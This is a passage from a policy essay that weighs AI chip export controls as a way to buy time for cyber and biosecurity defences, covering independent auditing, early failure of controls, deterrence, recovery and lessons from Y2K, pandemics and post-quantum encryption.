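(p × q − r) × D > C

If r is 0.1%, waiting makes sense only if the catastrophe would cost more than $20 trillion, and if r is 0.2% or more, waiting is never cheaper, however large the catastrophe. So officials who expect an enormous catastrophe need to study the side effects of their controls as carefully as they study the defences.

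### Who should judge?

Much of the evidence will come from organisations with a stake in whether the controls are relaxed. Leading AI developers know most about how dangerous their models are, and restrictions on rivals' chips protect their lead. Security agencies hold much of the intelligence about attackers and gain powers from the controls. Chip sellers benefit when controls are relaxed, and the server forecast of 2001 shows what can happen when officials rely on them. Someone else should check the evidence from all of these sources, since excluding it would leave very little.

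Dario Amodei has called for third-party evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Britain's AISI has the most relevant experience, from its tests on simulated networks. EU law provides for outside advice from a scientific panel of up to 60 experts (EUR-Lex). But the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain enforcement powers in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Besides testing models, somebody has to test hospitals, DNA suppliers and warehouses of respirators, which takes many more people and different skills.

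GAO's work on fast computers shows what an independent auditor can and can't do. GAO had no stake in computer sales, a law required it to review each change to the limit, and it undermined the government's main claim with a few phone calls to manufacturers. But it published its findings seven months after the President announced the new limit. The National Security Council had declined to discuss the decision with GAO, and departments had not acted on similar recommendations in its earlier reports.

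An auditor of AI controls would need to report before any decision on whether to relax them, and have a legal right to see company and government records. It should publish its methods and as much of the data as security allows. Elected politicians should still make the decision, because how much risk to accept is a political question. If they keep a control after defences have passed the tests, or lift one before then, they should have to explain why in public.

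## What happens if the window closes before defences are ready?

If chip controls fail early, a government can tighten them, restrict access to AI models, threaten attackers with punishment, or prepare to recover from attacks. Preparing to recover is the most dependable option against hacking, but it does little against a contagious virus. A delay that ends too soon can still leave people safer than no delay if defenders kept working during it. Defenders also need some warning, and how much they get depends on how the controls fail.

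### Gradual and sudden closings

Most of the trends that weaken chip controls are slow enough to watch. China has to test its lithography machines for years before it can mass-produce advanced chips with them, and analysts can measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. But even if the window closes gradually, defenders may get only four to seven months' notice of a given hacking skill.

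When a model leaks, defenders get almost no warning. They lose at most six months of preparation if a comparable open-weight model would have appeared in six months anyway, but they could lose years if nobody was publishing weights. The developer at least knows what its model can do, so it can warn software companies and give them access to the model on the same day.

A leap in efficiency can also close the window early. Suppose a dangerous capability takes a thousand times more compute than the cap allows. A fiftyfold efficiency gain, like the one Magic reported, would reduce that to twenty times. If the compute needed then kept falling threefold a year, the capability would fit under the cap after 2.7 years instead of 6.3. A published method gives defenders some notice, because somebody still has to train a dangerous model with it. If a developer keeps its method secret, outsiders may learn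 of it only when its models turn out better than its chips should allow.

A war over Taiwan could destroy most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips, though it would not give attackers any new ability. The controlling governments would have few new chips to withhold or to give to defenders. Existing data centres would keep running, so the United States would start with a large lead. Suppose the five biggest American owners have 14 million H100-equivalents and get no more, while Chinese companies have one million and add another million each year, roughly Huawei's output in 2026. China would need 13 years to catch up. If it added 12 million a year, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, it would need just over a year. Both figures assume that Chinese factories keep working through the war and that no chips wear out. Preparations for an invasion would probably be visible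 for weeks or months beforehand, which is too little time to build a new chip factory because that takes years.

### Tightening the limits

Toner compares limiting compute to controlling uranium in a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less of it. At first, governments would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains about three parts per million of uranium, or some 45 kilograms in the top metre of a one-hectare field. Inspectors would intrude on more people every year and still miss more bombs. The compute needed for a given AI capability does keep falling, although nuclear technology did not develop this way.

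The table below starts with a capability that first requires a training run the size of Grok 4's, and assumes that the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year.

| Years after the first model | H100s needed for a three-month run | Clusters of that size the mid-2026 stock could fill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 125 |
| 3 | 5,900 | 3,400 |
| 6 | 220 | 91,000 |
| 9 | 8 | 2.5 million |

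The last column divides the world's 20 million H100-equivalents into equal clusters. Nobody would do this in practice, but it shows how quickly the number of possible suspects grows. After nine years, inspectors would have to look for single servers. They would already have to do this to find groups that download a model instead of training one.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments at least did not have to rebuild that system every few years. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict AI controls to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would license every new model or restrict where AI researchers can travel. This is a fair demand because each tightening makes the next one easier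 to justify.

Tightening the cap once could still make sense if defences were nearly ready, since lowering it tenfold would give defenders about two more years against actors that train their own models.

### Guarding models and delaying releases

Better security for model weights makes leaks and thefts less likely, but it costs developers money and slows down staff who need the weights for their work. It also can't protect models whose weights are already public.

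Delaying open releases does more harm to outsiders. Bernardi and colleagues credit open models with encouraging innovation, spreading power among more people and letting outsiders examine how the models behave. A delay would also have to cover Chinese developers. If the United States alone had banned open releases by December 2026, attackers would have lost access to Amazon's Ergo but could still have downloaded Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot did weaken that model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it, so some restraint is possible without a treaty.

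### Deterrence and recovery

Threats of punishment work best on attackers who expect to be identified and have something to lose, including most governments and some criminals. They work less well on a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, or a gang whose own government will not arrest it. Police also need better ways to trace AI agents to the people who started them.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a harsher form of deterrence between states, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, or to lose control of its AI, would threaten to sabotage the rival's project. It could start with covert cyberattacks and, at the extreme, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they want governments to state in advance how they would escalate,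 and to build data centres away from cities.

Such threats could partly replace chip controls once China had enough chips of its own. They would carry a risk of war, perhaps because one side misread what a data centre was being used for. They would not stop a gang with a downloaded model, since bombing the developer's data centre would not delete the gang's copy.

Recovery from a cyberattack does not depend on how the attacker got the capability. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped much of the shipping company Maersk's computer network. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days and put its losses at $250–300 million. By luck, a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the machine that held the only surviving copy of data Maersk needed to rebuild the network. Any company can deliberately keep an offline copy of such data.

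Relying on recovery means accepting that some attacks succeed. A hospital that gets its computers back after ten days has still turned patients away. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned in November 2026 that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. Recovery is a much poorer fallback against an engineered virus, because the virus keeps spreading while people treat the first patients.

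### Does extra time make people complacent?

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments will rely on controls and neglect other defences. Delay could encourage that neglect by keeping the harm out of sight, or discourage it by giving people a deadline they can meet. Past preparations for known dangers give some idea of which is more likely.

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer published a warning in 1971, but most organisations did little until the mid-1990s. In May 1997, 21% of the US government's most important systems were ready. The share rose to 40% a year later and to over 90% by spring 1999, and few serious failures followed. Some countries that had spent much less also had few failures, so part of the roughly $300 billion spent worldwide was probably unnecessary. Still, a close and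 certain date prompted far more work than two decades of notice had. Owners could also test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, and no attacker was looking for the programs they had missed.

Nobody knows in advance when a pandemic will start. The United States gave out about 85 million N95 respirators during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and never replaced most of them. Britain rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in 2016 and found its plans inadequate, but by June 2020 it had carried out only 8 of the 22 recommendations. South Korea was better prepared for testing. After an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law to let laboratories use new tests in an emergency, and they were using a Covid test by early February 2020. A small, recent disaster seems to have prompted more work than a forecast of a large one. If so, the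 attacks of autumn 2026 may lead to more improvement in hospital security than the earlier warnings did.

Neither case shows that controls cause complacency, because nobody had used controls to buy the time. Governments neglected pandemic preparation without that excuse.

### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Encryption is a closer parallel to AI, because nobody knows when the threat will arrive and the defences are unfinished. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has yet built one large enough. The United States published its first main standards for replacement encryption in August 2024.

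Progress since then has been uneven. Just 21% of organisations in a PwC survey were putting quantum-resistant measures in place (Townsend, 2026, *Enterprises Struggle to Prepare for AI and Quantum Threats, PwC Says*), but about 70% of British internet traffic already has such protection (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The two figures are compatible because a browser company or cloud provider can switch millions of users to quantum-resistant encryption through automatic updates, while a factory has to change its own equipment.

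Some of the delay looks like complacency. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that some people may see its deadlines as more optional than it intended. He rejected the excuse that powerful quantum computers might never arrive. Another cause, according to Kerner (2026) in *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change*, is that companies struggle to find vulnerable encryption in old systems and in systems their suppliers control. Giving those companies the tools and staff to find it will help more than urging them to hurry.

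On 2 December 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography at once. Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined the American and British calls to switch faster (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Whitehouse confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

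For some data, the window may already have closed. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it later, and some of it could still do damage a decade from now, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a simple test. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years and the old encryption will fail in z years, some secrets will come out too early if

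x + y > z

For example, suppose a hospital needs five years to switch to new encryption, its records must stay private for 20 years, and its current encryption will fail in 15. A record sent just before the switch would become readable ten years too soon, even though the hospital switched before the old encryption failed.

There is good reason to replace key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, before digital signatures, which prove where a message or software update came from. An attacker can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it later, but can forge a signature only after breaking the signature method. An American order of June 2026 follows this sequence for the most important systems, with a deadline of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the same sequence in products, with key exchange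 shipping and signatures lagging.

The objection that extra time breeds complacency therefore seems right only when that time has no deadline. A government that uses chip controls to gain time should publish the date by which it expects them to stop working against each kind of attacker, and treat that date as the deadline for the defensive work.

### Would a failed delay be worse than none?

As an invented example, suppose a laboratory demonstrates a dangerous hacking skill, and 5% of a country's hospitals secure themselves against it each month, so that all are safe after 20 months. Without controls, criminals have the skill after six months, when 70% of the hospitals are still vulnerable, and the average exposure across all hospitals is 4.9 months. If controls delay the criminals until month 12, they still get the skill eight months before every hospital is safe, but only 40% of the hospitals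 are vulnerable by then and the average exposure falls to 1.6 months.

Complacency could cancel this gain. If the hospitals worked at half speed until the criminals had the skill, only 30% would be safe after 12 months, the same share as after six months without controls. In general, if the window would last w months without controls and the controls add *a* months, they reduce exposure only if work continues at more than

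w / (w + a)

of its normal speed, which is one-half in this example. Partial preparation is worth less for defences that need wide coverage, such as DNA screening, which brings little benefit until about half of all suppliers take part.

The sum also leaves out harms that outlast the controls. If the controls helped China to build a separate chip supply chain, governments would find it harder to delay the next dangerous capability. Resentment could do damage sooner, because DNA screening needs China's cooperation and Chinese officials may not want to help governments that cut off their chips. People at home may ignore their government's next warning if it promised that the controls would hold. They may also ignore it if the controls succeed and nothing goes wrong, just as many people concluded from the quiet New Year of 2000 that the Y2K bug had been a hoax.

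For hacking, a delay that ends too early is probably still better than no delay, because each organisation that finishes its repairs is safer whatever the others do. For engineered pandemics, it could be worse than no delay if it led China to withhold cooperation on screening and governments stockpiled nothing in the meantime.

### Preparing without knowing how the window will close

Organisations can prepare for unexpected discoveries by making their encryption easy to replace, an approach called cryptographic agility. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to list where they use public-key encryption and decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. A purchasing rule like this is cheap because buyers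 replace their equipment anyway, but it takes full effect only when they have replaced all the old equipment.

Agility also protects against flaws in the replacements. Anthropic's research on two of the new standards poses no practical threat to them, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind them over the long run. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace because cryptography is developing faster than they are used to.

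Offline backups and rehearsed recovery plans are useful after a model leaks, after a leap in efficiency, and in a war, when cyberattacks on infrastructure would be especially likely. Respirators also protect people from natural outbreaks, so money spent on them is not wasted if no AI-assisted attack comes. AI developers could prepare for a leak by agreeing in advance which software companies and hospital suppliers to call, and by testing how quickly they could give them the leaked model. This would cost very little and could save days when attackers and defenders start at the same time.

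Chip factories outside Taiwan are a more expensive precaution. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them in the United States, partly because of the risk to Taiwan. The factories would help mainly in a war, and a government has to pay for them years before it can know whether war is coming.
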